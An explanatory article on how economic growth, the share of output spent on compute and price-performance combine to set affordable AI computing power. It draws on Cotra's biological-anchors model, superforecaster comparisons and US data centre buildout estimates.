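# Economic growth and how much computing power it can buy

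## The steps from national output to computing power

Affordable compute is the amount of computation that a buyer, or a whole economy, could pay for in a given year. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate it because developers have made AI systems more capable largely by training them with more computation, and running the finished systems takes a great deal more. The chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity all cost money, so forecasts that look ten or twenty years ahead tend to include an estimate of the economy's size by then.

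The amount of computing power an economy buys in a year is exactly its annual output, times the fraction of that output spent on computing, times the amount of arithmetic each dollar of that spending buys. Most of the difficulty lies in defining these quantities and making sure that a dollar means the same thing at every step.

### National output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services produced within a country, usually over a year. US GDP was $27.8 trillion in 2023, $29.3 trillion in 2024 and $30.8 trillion in 2025, according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP, and forecasters use it when the buyers of computation could be anywhere.

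Those figures are nominal, meaning they value each year's output at that year's prices. Nominal GDP rises when a country produces more or when the same output costs more. To get real GDP, statisticians remove the price changes using a deflator, a price index for output as a whole. In the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), nominal GDP grew 5.0% in 2025, prices rose 2.8% and real GDP grew 2.1% (1.021 × 1.028 is about 1.050). In 2024, nominal GDP grew 5.3%, prices rose 2.5% and real GDP grew 2.8%.

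The partial shutdown of the US federal government from October 1 to November 12, 2025 shows the difference between nominal and real growth. Furloughed employees did no work but later received back pay, so the government spent as much on them as usual and got less work in return. The Bureau of Economic Analysis left nominal pay unchanged and recorded a temporary rise in the price of federal labor. It estimates that the lost work reduced real growth in the fourth quarter by about 1.0 percentage point.

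(That point is at an annual rate, as quarterly US growth figures generally are: the rate at which the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Real growth of 0.7% in that quarter meant an actual rise of 0.2%. Quarterly rates jump about a good deal. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), real growth was 4.3% and nominal growth 6.2%. For questions about compute, whole years are the better guide.)

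### Computation, its price and its share of output

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can do roughly 10^15 of them per second at the numerical precision common in AI training. Analysts often convert a mix of older and newer chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, that counting FLOP probably understates the gains from newer chips, which also have more memory and faster connections to one another.

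Price-performance is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. It can improve even when the price of a chip or a computer stays level or rises. An example on the economics blog Conversable Economist is the US consumer price index for computers, which fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. The drop means that a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 computer would have cost about three-quarters less by 2018, when few people would have wanted one. It doesn't mean that shoppers paid three-quarters less for the computers they bought.

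The compute share is nominal spending on compute divided by nominal GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis warns against using inflation-adjusted "chained-dollar" figures to judge how important a component of GDP is, particularly when its price moves quickly relative to other prices. For example, US investment in software in 2025 was 2.5% of GDP at current prices. The chained-dollar figures, which have 2017 as their reference year, give 3.6%, which overstates the share because software has become cheaper relative to everything else since then.

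"Spending on compute" can mean the cost of buying chips or the cost of using them for a year. A company that buys $1 billion of chips has made $1 billion of capital expenditure this year, but will use them for several years. The cost of using them for one year, roughly what the company would pay to rent them, is only part of that sum. A year's purchases add to the installed stock of chips, while a year's computing comes from the whole stock, including what remains from earlier purchases. If purchases were steady and chips lasted five years, the newest fifth of the stock would provide a fifth of the computing, or rather more if chips kept improving. Recent purchases have been far from steady. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US AI capacity grew from 3.41 million H100-equivalents in 2024 to 10.7 million in 2025, so about two-thirds of the 2025 capacity was growth since the year before.

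Forecasts often concern a single training run, the long computation that produces one AI model, but GDP bears only on the total computing power from which that run takes its share. The total also covers inference (running finished models for users), experiments, failed runs, and the generation of training data. So little public information exists on how the total is divided that Korinek and McKelvey assume half goes to inference and half to training and research. At the average cost implied by their 2025 estimates, about $20,500 per H100-equivalent per year, a training run that occupied 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would cost around $500 million. It would use only about 0.2% of that year's US capacity. A developer could make such a run many times larger without any growth in the total or in GDP, by taking chips away from other work or renting them from other companies.

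### The identity

With these definitions the relation is

C = Y × s × e

where C is the computation done in a year, Y is GDP, s is the compute share and e is price-performance. The units check: dollars per year, times a fraction, times FLOP per dollar, gives FLOP per year. It is an identity, true by the meaning of the terms, because Y × s is just spending on compute.

Percentage growth rates don't add up neatly when they are large, so it helps to work with logarithmic ones. Write g for the natural logarithm of the ratio between one year's value and the previous year's. Then

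g(C) = g(Y) + g(s) + g(e)

The logarithmic growth rate is almost the same as the ordinary rate for small changes but much lower for large ones. Growth of 5% is 0.049 in logarithmic terms, and growth of 213% is 1.14. Using logarithms gives each factor a definite contribution that doesn't depend on the order in which the factors are taken.

C is the same whether Y is nominal or real GDP, as long as e is measured in the same dollars. If Y is real GDP, e has to be FLOP per constant dollar rather than per current dollar, and its growth rate is higher by the inflation removed from Y. Multiplying a forecast of real GDP by a trend in FLOP per current dollar understates the growth of C by two or three percentage points a year at recent US inflation, which is about as much as real GDP grows.

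### A worked example: the United States, 2023 to 2025

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI compute was $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025, a rise of about 144% a year. Physical capacity rose faster, by about 213% a year. Combining their estimates with FRED's nominal GDP figures gives each term of the identity.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Growth per year | Logarithmic growth per year | Part of the total |
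|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP (Y) | $27.8 trillion | $30.8 trillion | 5% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Compute share (s) | 0.13% | 0.71% | 132% | 0.84 | 74% |
| Price-performance (e), in H100-equivalents per $1 million a year | 29.5 | 48.8 | 29% | 0.25 | 22% |
| AI computing capacity (C), in H100-equivalents | 1.09 million | 10.7 million | 213% | 1.14 | 100% |

GDP growth accounts for about 4% of the growth in capacity, measured logarithmically. If the compute share and price-performance had stayed at their 2023 levels, capacity would have risen by about 11% in two years. Instead it rose almost tenfold, and nearly three-quarters of that growth, on the same measure, came from Americans and their customers putting a larger fraction of output into AI computing. In real terms, GDP's contribution falls to 2% and that of price-performance rises to 24%.

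The GDP figures are the most reliable of these numbers. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, the bureau revised its estimates for 2021 onward in September 2026, so newer tables differ slightly from the ones used here. But an error of one percentage point in each year's GDP growth would change GDP's part of the total by less than one point.

The spending figures are much less certain, because Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending rather than observing it. They used the electricity consumption of data centers to work out how many hours chips of each type had run. They multiplied those hours by each chip's speed to get capacity, and by a rental price to get spending. They held the rental price of each type of chip constant over time, so the 29% annual gain in price-performance comes entirely from replacing older chips with newer ones that do more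 per dollar of rent. If the rent for any given chip fell during those years, actual spending grew more slowly than the table implies, and price-performance grew faster. For example, if rents for each type hypothetically fell by 20% a year, the rising share would account for 54% of the growth in capacity and price-performance for 42%.

GDP's share would still be 4%, because it depends only on GDP and physical capacity, not on rental prices. The capacity estimate is uncertain too, but only a very large error would make GDP's share large. Even if capacity had grown by only 100% a year, GDP growth would have supplied about 7% of that growth. Korinek and McKelvey's alternative estimate, which covers the whole world and uses chip sales instead of electricity, shows spending growing even faster, by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

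This accounting doesn't establish what caused what. The three factors can affect one another. A rush to buy chips raises the share and may also push up chip prices, which lowers e. A booming economy may make investors more willing to pay for data centers, in which case some of the rise in the share is an indirect effect of growth. Nobody sets the share aside from national income, and the ratio of spending to US GDP includes money from foreign customers, who pay for some of the computing done in the United States.

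### Two questions about growth

How much GDP growth matters to the computing power that can be bought depends on how far ahead one looks and on what happens to the compute share of GDP and to price-performance, so two years of data are not enough to conclude that it hardly matters. The compute share was 0.71% in 2025. If it kept rising by 132% a year, spending on compute would exceed US GDP in 2031, so the rise will have to slow well before then. If the share stopped rising altogether while GDP and price-performance kept to their recent pace, capacity would grow by about 35% a year, and GDP growth would supply a sixth of that instead of a twenty-fifth.

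Growth in GDP does not necessarily mean that more computing can be done, because GDP includes everything from surgery to servers. US real GDP grew 2.1% in 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis attributes 0.49 percentage points of that growth to consumer spending on health care and 0.37 to investment in information processing equipment (before subtracting imports, which include a lot of such equipment). More health care raises measured output without adding any chips. It increases the amount of computing the country can afford only if the economy can turn the extra output, or the income from it, into chips and electricity at roughly the prices the forecast assumes.

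## How growth rates enter forecasts of affordable compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, released a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimates when a developer might be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The report became one of the most influential forecasts of AI progress. It includes an explicit rate of economic growth, so readers can change the rate and see how the forecast changes.

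Cotra answered in two steps, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, mostly by comparison with the brain. Her median estimates ranged from about 10^28 FLOP, if training resembles what one brain does while growing to adulthood, to about 10^41 FLOP, if it resembles the whole evolution of nervous systems. She then estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each year from 2025 to 2100, given the price of computation, the pace of algorithmic improvement and the most that anyone would pay for a single training run. GDP enters the forecast only as a limit on that payment.

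### Cotra's spending assumptions

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP in the country with the largest economy. Cotra also assumed that this country's GDP would grow by 3% a year and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. That halving means price-performance would rise by 32% a year, close to the recent US rate of 29%. The amounts are in 2020 dollars, so the 3% is real growth.

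The spending part fits in one line:

S(t) = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2) and 1% × Y × 1.03^(t − 2025)

where S(t) is the cost of the largest training run in year t and Y is GDP in 2025. In Cotra's own version the doubling time lengthens as spending nears the ceiling, whereas this formula has a sharp corner there. The corner makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

The 1% is a ceiling for one training run, so the compute share would be higher. For example, if a run at that ceiling used a tenth of that year's AI computing, the compute share would be 10%.

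*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's reasons for these numbers. The cost of the largest training run had to double about every six months from 2020 to reach $1 billion in 2025, and Cotra thought this matched the recent pace and the resources of companies such as Google. She based her 2040 figure on how much a company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Large technology companies had market values close to $1 trillion, and she guessed that one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for a promising enough project. A company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project by 2040. A whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, so she put the run at about $100 billion.

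Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes a doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two.

The 1% comes from two American megaprojects. Cotra estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and that the Apollo program cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. That is roughly 0.3% and 0.9% of GDP per year. A training run at her 1% ceiling would cost less than either project did in total, but if the developer paid for it within a single year, it would take a slightly larger share of GDP than Apollo did in an average peak year.

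She chose the 3% figure because she expected spending on computation to eventually grow only as fast as the largest economy, and 3% was close to average US growth over the previous few decades.

### When the growth rate starts to matter

Take US GDP in 2025 as $24 trillion in 2020 dollars. One percent of that is $240 billion, or 240 times the cost of the 2025 run. In logarithmic terms the cost of the largest run grows by 0.347 a year (ln 2 / 2) and GDP by 0.030 (ln 1.03), so the gap between the run and the ceiling closes at 0.317 a year. The run reaches the ceiling after

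ln 240 / 0.317 = 5.48 / 0.317 ≈ 17.3 years

or in 2042, at a cost of about $400 billion. If GDP grows by 1% a year instead, the date is 2041. If it grows by 5%, the date is 2043.

Until then, the growth rate makes no difference to affordable compute. The amount a developer will pay follows a schedule that doesn't depend on GDP, and a larger GDP only makes that amount a smaller share of it. Under these assumptions, a forecast for 2035 would be the same at any growth rate from zero upwards.

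(The separation is a little artificial. What a company can raise depends on its profits and its share price, which have something to do with the state of the economy. Cotra herself wrote in 2022 that a $1 billion run by 2025 had become a little less likely, because of a market downturn that had hit technology companies hard.)

The other assumptions affect the forecast date much more than growth does. Each row below changes one of these assumptions and holds the rest fixed.

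| Assumption changed | Year in which spending reaches the ceiling | Spending on the largest run in 2100 (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None (3% growth, 1% ceiling, doubling every 2 years) | 2042 | $2.2 trillion |
| GDP growth of 1% | 2041 | $0.5 trillion |
| GDP growth of 5% | 2043 | $9.3 trillion |
| Ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | 2035 | $0.2 trillion |
| Ceiling of 10% of GDP | 2050 | $22 trillion |
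| Spending doubles every 2.5 years | 2047 | $2.2 trillion |
| Largest run of 2025 costs $300 million | 2046 | $2.2 trillion |

The $300 million in the last row was Cotra's own conservative figure for 2025. Even her rounding of the doubling time affects the date more than growth does. With a doubling time of 2.3 years instead of two, spending reaches the ceiling about two and a half years later, while raising growth from 1% to 5% delays it by about two years.

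Over the 75 years to 2100, 3% annual growth multiplies GDP by 9.2 and 1% growth multiplies it by 2.1, so the faster-growing economy can afford about 4.4 times the spending. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, falling prices increase affordable compute by the same factor in a little over five years. By 2050, which was Cotra's median date for transformative AI when she wrote the report, the difference in growth rates produces a factor of only 1.6, equivalent to less than two years of falling prices. Her estimates of how much computation the training would take span thirteen orders of magnitude, while a factor of 4.4 is about two-thirds of one order of magnitude.

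Falling prices can't make up the difference indefinitely, though, because Cotra set a maximum of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years from her 2025 figure of 4 × 10^17, it reaches that maximum in about 2078. After that, only GDP growth increases the physical computation a developer can buy in the model. From 2025 to 2100, the computation in the largest affordable run rises more than five-billionfold. GDP growth accounts for about a tenth of that increase, measured logarithmically, compared with 4% in the United States between 2023 and 2025.

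A spending ceiling of 1% of gross world product might be as reasonable as 1% of US GDP, because the companies that train the largest models sell and raise money worldwide. Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, uses gross world product, which it sets at $117 trillion for that year, about four times US GDP. Using gross world product in Cotra's model would let spending keep doubling for another four and a half years.

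The Direct Approach model also lets one compare the uncertainty in economic growth with the uncertainty in the spending ceiling, the largest share of gross world product that anyone would spend on a training run. Epoch AI's central figure for growth in gross world product is 1.9% a year, from an OECD projection, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 0.4% and 4.75%. The 80% range for the ceiling is 0.0137% to 1.46%, so the top is more than 100 times the bottom. After twenty years, an economy growing at 4.75% a year would be only 2.3 times the size of one that started equal and grew at 0.4%. It would take about 110 years for the ratio between the two economies to match the ratio between the two ceilings.

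Some forecasts leave out economic growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* forecasts when the most expensive training run will cost more than $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. It takes that threshold from Cotra and does not raise it for later growth. This makes little difference to the forecast, because the paper estimates that training costs had been rising about threefold a year. At that pace, ten years of 3% growth would delay the date when costs pass the threshold by about three months.

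### The forecasting tournament

Cotra's assumptions were one person's judgment, and she stressed how unsure she was of several of them. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, forecast some of the same quantities. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar replaced Cotra's values for these quantities in her model with the superforecasters' median forecasts.

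| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years in the report, 2.5 in Hadshar's comparison | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
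| Spending ceiling and GDP growth | 1% and 3% | No question asked (Cotra's values kept) |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

The two columns don't match exactly. For instance, the tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for discounts for large buyers, and the tournament's question about algorithms covered only one test of image recognition. But most of the disagreement over spending is real. Many forecasters multiplied the current cost of a large run by a modest factor. Some thought that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, or pointed to budget cuts at Meta and Google. Those with higher forecasts reasoned as Cotra had, from company budgets and past megaprojects.

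With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending contributed more to this gap than any other input.

Yet GDP growth has almost no effect on the superforecasters' version, because spending stays far below the ceiling. If spending starts at $35 million in 2025 and doubles every 8.4 years, the largest run of 2100 costs about $17 billion, which is less than 0.01% of GDP if the economy has grown by 3% a year. Hadshar also ran a version with the highest plausible spending, which starts at $70 million and doubles every 6.7 years. The largest run of 2100 then costs $164 billion, which 1% of GDP would cover even if the US economy didn't grow at all after 2025. Different assumptions about buyers' willingness to pay can therefore move a forecast by forty years, while different assumptions about GDP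 growth hardly change it.

The superforecasters' spending forecasts proved too low. They made their last updates on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the year's largest training run cost $61 million, well above the tournament's median for the end of 2024.

### Warnings that training would cost more than GDP

Other analysts had instead started with a trend in computation that was too fast for any plausible economy to pay for it for long. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, reported that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling about every three and a half months. The company's researchers expected cost to end this growth eventually. But they thought the absolute limits were still far away, because the largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while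 the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware. The limits were far away in money but closer in time, since a quantity that grows tenfold every year gets from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years.

Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) estimated how long the trend could remain affordable, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of the largest experiment so far, AlphaGo Zero, at roughly $10 million. He set the ceiling at 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as Cotra would two years later. At those rates, the cost would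 reach the ceiling, a 20,000-fold increase, in five to six years. A private company with $20 billion to spend would have to stop after 3.5 to 4.5 years. Even a thousandfold improvement in hardware, on top of the usual improvement, would extend the trend by only another three to four years.

Carey held GDP constant. If he had let it grow by 3% a year, he would have put the end of the trend about a month later. He also found that for the trend to last much more than a decade, the economy's output would have to grow tenfold or more every year.

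Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They used a doubling time of 3.4 months and Google's rental prices for AI chips. On the trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. If the price of computation stayed the same, the cost of training the largest model would exceed US GDP in June 2026. That date would move to November 2026 if price-performance doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

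Lohn and Musser assumed that GDP would grow 3% a year from 2019, with a range of 2% to 5%. Raising growth from 2% to 5% delays the date when costs on their trend line overtake GDP by about a month, because those costs double every 3.4 months and seven years of the faster growth makes GDP only 22% larger than the slower growth would.

The percentage of GDP chosen as the spending limit does matter, and the two analyses disagree even about what Apollo cost. Carey divided NASA's 1966 budget of $4.5 billion by that year's GDP of $815 billion and got about half a percent. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's cost at 2.2% of GDP a year. The estimates differ by a factor of about four, which an economy growing by 3% a year would take about 47 years to make up.

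Lohn and Musser thought it highly unlikely that anyone would spend a year's GDP on one model, and concluded that the trend in training compute would have to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They had some evidence that it had. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train (one petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day), compared with the 20,000 that the trend predicted. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports a sharper slowdown, with around ten doublings in the largest training run between 2015 and 2018 and less than one between 2018 and 2021.

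The warnings that the trend couldn't last were right, but the size of the economy had nothing to do with how it ended. GPT-3 cost only perhaps $5 million to $12 million. Lohn and Musser's estimates in CSET's *AI and Compute* suggest that other limits would have come first anyway. They calculated that by the end of 2025 a model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years, and splitting the work among that many chips was already a difficult engineering problem.

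Because the trend has slowed since then, a later estimate puts the date when training costs would pass GDP about a decade further off. According to Fortune (2024), Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI calculated in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. Heim thought a developer would need very capable AI to justify spending even 1% of GDP.

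### How Cotra's forecast has fared

In 2025 John Crox compared recent data with the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's. Most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the comparison to explain why Cotra's forecast of human-level AI around 2050 had come to look about twenty years too late.

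Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare forecast and actual growth in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute for the largest models to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their forecasts for spending and price-performance were fairly close. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which added some growth. Their large error was in algorithms, which they had expected to improve by about 30% a year, while the data showed about 200%.

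By those figures, an algorithmic gain of 3.0 times a year instead of 1.3 accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured logarithmically, and physical computation accounts for the rest. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for human-level AI.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs between 2012 and 2019, in which the computation needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on something so broad. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research suggested that algorithms instead improve much faster on hard tasks, where a lot of room for improvement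 remains, than on easy ones like the image test.

The favorable assessment of Cotra's spending forecast depends on which part of it one considers. She projected that spending would double every six months up to 2025 and every two years afterwards. The slower rate is only 41% a year, while Korinek and McKelvey estimate that total US spending on AI compute grew by about 144% a year between 2023 and 2025, though spending on the single largest run needn't keep pace with the total. Her level for 2025 was probably somewhat high. On the trend in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

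The comparison doesn't test the 3% growth rate. Spending on the largest run was far below 1% of GDP throughout the period ($1 billion is about 0.003% of US GDP in 2025), so Cotra's forecasts for those years would have been the same with growth of 1% or 5%. A model can therefore forecast spending well even if its growth rate is badly wrong. Cotra's growth rate was reasonable, but the model's error in algorithmic progress compounds to a factor of about 65 over five years. Over the same five years, growth of 5% instead of 1% makes an economy 21% larger.

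The assumed rate of economic growth matters little until spending approaches the ceiling, which happens in 2042 on Cotra's schedule but could happen much sooner. If the cost of the largest training run started at $1 billion in 2025 and rose by 144% a year, it would reach 1% of US GDP in 2031, and whether GDP grew by 1% or 5% a year would change that date by less than four months. From then on, spending on the largest run could grow only as fast as the economy, unless someone was willing to spend more than 1% of GDP on it.

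## What share of output can go to compute

The share of US GDP spent on compute rose from 0.13% in 2023 to 0.71% in 2025. Cotra's 1% ceiling applies to a single training run, so it doesn't limit this total share.

The share of output that goes to compute rises when buyers come to prefer compute to other purchases. It can also rise earlier, if investors pay for chips that they expect customers to want. The share is limited by how much money savers and lenders will advance, and by how much customers will eventually spend to repay it.

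### When cheaper compute raises the share

A lower price lets buyers get the same amount of compute for less money, but it also leads them to buy more. Which effect wins depends on the price elasticity of demand, written η: a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by about η%. If demand also grows in proportion to GDP, then

Q = k × Y × p^(−η)

where Q is the quantity of compute, Y is GDP, p is the price of compute relative to other prices, and k stands for everything else that affects demand. Spending is p × Q, so the compute share is

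s = pQ / Y = k × p^(1−η)

If η is 1, the price of compute doesn't affect the share. Cheaper compute raises the share if η is above 1 and lowers it if η is below 1. For example, halving the price raises the share by 41% if η is 1.5 and lowers it by 29% if η is 0.5.

In early 2025 Epoch AI argued that AI is on the favorable side of this line. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a strong model with about a tenth of the usual computation, and many commentators concluded that demand for chips would fall. Epoch AI treated better algorithms as a cut in the price of AI and gave two reasons why spending should rise as a result. Better algorithms let developers get more from a large training run, so they have more reason to pay for one. Customers will also use cheaper AI services in place of other things, above all human labor. Its main evidence is that the computation needed for a given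 level of performance had been falling about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold.

(Epoch AI states the condition using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and everything else. In the standard model with constant σ, η − 1 = (σ − 1)(1 − s), so η and σ are always on the same side of 1. As the share grows, η gets closer to 1, and a given price cut raises the share by less.)

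The US figures for 2023 to 2025 allow a rough test. Price-performance rose by about 32% a year after inflation, and the share rose by 132% a year. If falling prices alone caused the rise, η must have been about 4, which is very high. But buyers want what AI can do, and the price of that fell faster than the price of FLOP. Adding a threefold annual gain from algorithms lowers the required η to 1.6. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reports in *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026) that an OECD quality-adjusted price index for text models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That rate of decline would require an η of a little over 2.

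All these calculations hold k constant, but k surely rose, because models became able to do work they couldn't do before and companies bought chips for products they had yet to sell. If k grew by 145% a year, the hardware figures fit an η of 0.8 just as well. So Epoch AI's evidence refutes the claim that better algorithms must reduce spending, but it doesn't establish that η is above 1.

The longer history is mixed. Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computers went from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. It then declined, and Epoch AI put it at about 0.6% in early 2025. (That figure covers purchases of all computing hardware, so it isn't comparable with the 0.71%, which is an estimate of what a year's use of AI chips cost.)

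Over such long periods, η doesn't have to be far from 1 to make a large difference. With an η of 1.33, a trillionfold fall in price would raise the share ten-thousandfold. If price-performance improved by 30% a year, an η of about 0.92 would explain the fall in the share since 2000. Epoch AI attributes this fall to markets filling up, because a second smartphone is of little use to someone who already has one.

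Epoch AI thinks AI could escape this pattern because it might do the work of people in most jobs. Workers' pay is about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times the 0.6% spent on computing hardware, and an employer would gain by switching to any AI system that did the same work for less than the wage. Employers might therefore be willing to spend about 60% of GDP on AI, but they could end up spending much less. If chip makers can expand supply, competition will push the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the models. Whether employers would then buy enough extra AI work to keep total spending near the old wage bill again depends on η.

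### How long the rise can last

If the share kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would be 3.8% in 2027, 8.9% in 2028, 21% in 2029 and 48% in 2030. It would reach 5% in a little over two years and 100% in just under six.

Errors in the estimated 2025 share hardly affect these dates. If the true share was half the estimate, each date would be about ten months later. Economic growth affects them even less. If nominal GDP grew by 10% a year instead of 5%, the share would reach 100% about four months later.

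Once the share of output spent on compute stops rising, computing capacity would double every 27 months if GDP and price-performance kept growing at recent rates. Between 2023 and 2025, it doubled every seven months. If the share kept rising but more slowly, the doubling time would fall between the two.

| Path of the US compute share after 2025 | Growth in computing capacity per year |
|---|---|
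| Keeps rising by 132% a year | 213% |
| Rises steadily to 5% in 2030 | 100% |
| Rises steadily to 5% in 2035 | 65% |
| Stays at 0.71% | 35% |

Raising the share of output spent on compute from 0.71% to 5% would give a one-time sevenfold increase in computing capacity. If the share stayed at 0.71%, GDP growth and better chips would produce the same increase in about six and a half years.

### What the planned buildout would cost

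*Financing the AI Buildout* gives the most detailed estimate of how much the United States might spend. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, presented the paper at a Brookings Institution conference in September 2026.

He starts with the cost of a data-center campus that draws 200 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power. The rest can run about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at 142 kilowatts a rack. The buildings cost about $2.2 billion, substations and other power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

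He then estimates how much capacity developers will build. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* reports that in his central case, 182.8 gigawatts start operating between 2025 and 2032 and another 117.2 gigawatts later. Developers never complete a further 226.9 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of the total. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the capacity that opens by 2032 costs about $7.5 trillion. Spending through 2032 on campuses that open later raises the cost to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

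Economic growth has a modest effect on that percentage. Dividing $10.3 trillion by eight years of output gives 3.5% if nominal GDP grows 5% a year and 3.8% if it grows 3%. The assumption about unfinished projects matters far more, since building the other 226.9 gigawatts would cost another $9.3 trillion.

By this estimate, the AI buildout would take a larger share of US output than canals, railroads, electrification, interstate highways or telecommunications networks did. The percentages for the earlier booms are rough, and they differ between the September paper and a draft Van Nieuwerburgh circulated in March.

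| Average annual investment as a share of US GDP | March 2026 draft | September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | A little over 1% |
| Telecommunications and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |

Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had not calculated all the historical figures the same way, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure, by contrast, includes the chips, which are arguably the counterpart of the trains and account for about two-thirds of the cost. The buildings and power infrastructure alone would come to about 1.2% of GDP a year, roughly half the railroad figure.

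The 3.63% isn't a forecast of the compute share either, because it measures investment, including buildings and power equipment that will last for decades.

Company spending has been rising fast enough to make the projection look possible. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made about $97 billion of capital expenditure in 2020. By 2025 the yearly total had passed $400 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. West (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that the four companies other than Oracle spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Yicai.

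Those totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI. Goldman Sachs forecast in August that AI investment inside the United States alone would reach $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8% of GDP, Yicai reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that the big companies' spending on computing clusters, about $670 billion, equals 2% of US GDP. If 1.8% is right for 2026 and the share was no higher in 2025, investment would have to average at least 4.2% of GDP from 2027 to 2032 to match Van Nieuwerburgh's projection.

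### Where the money comes from

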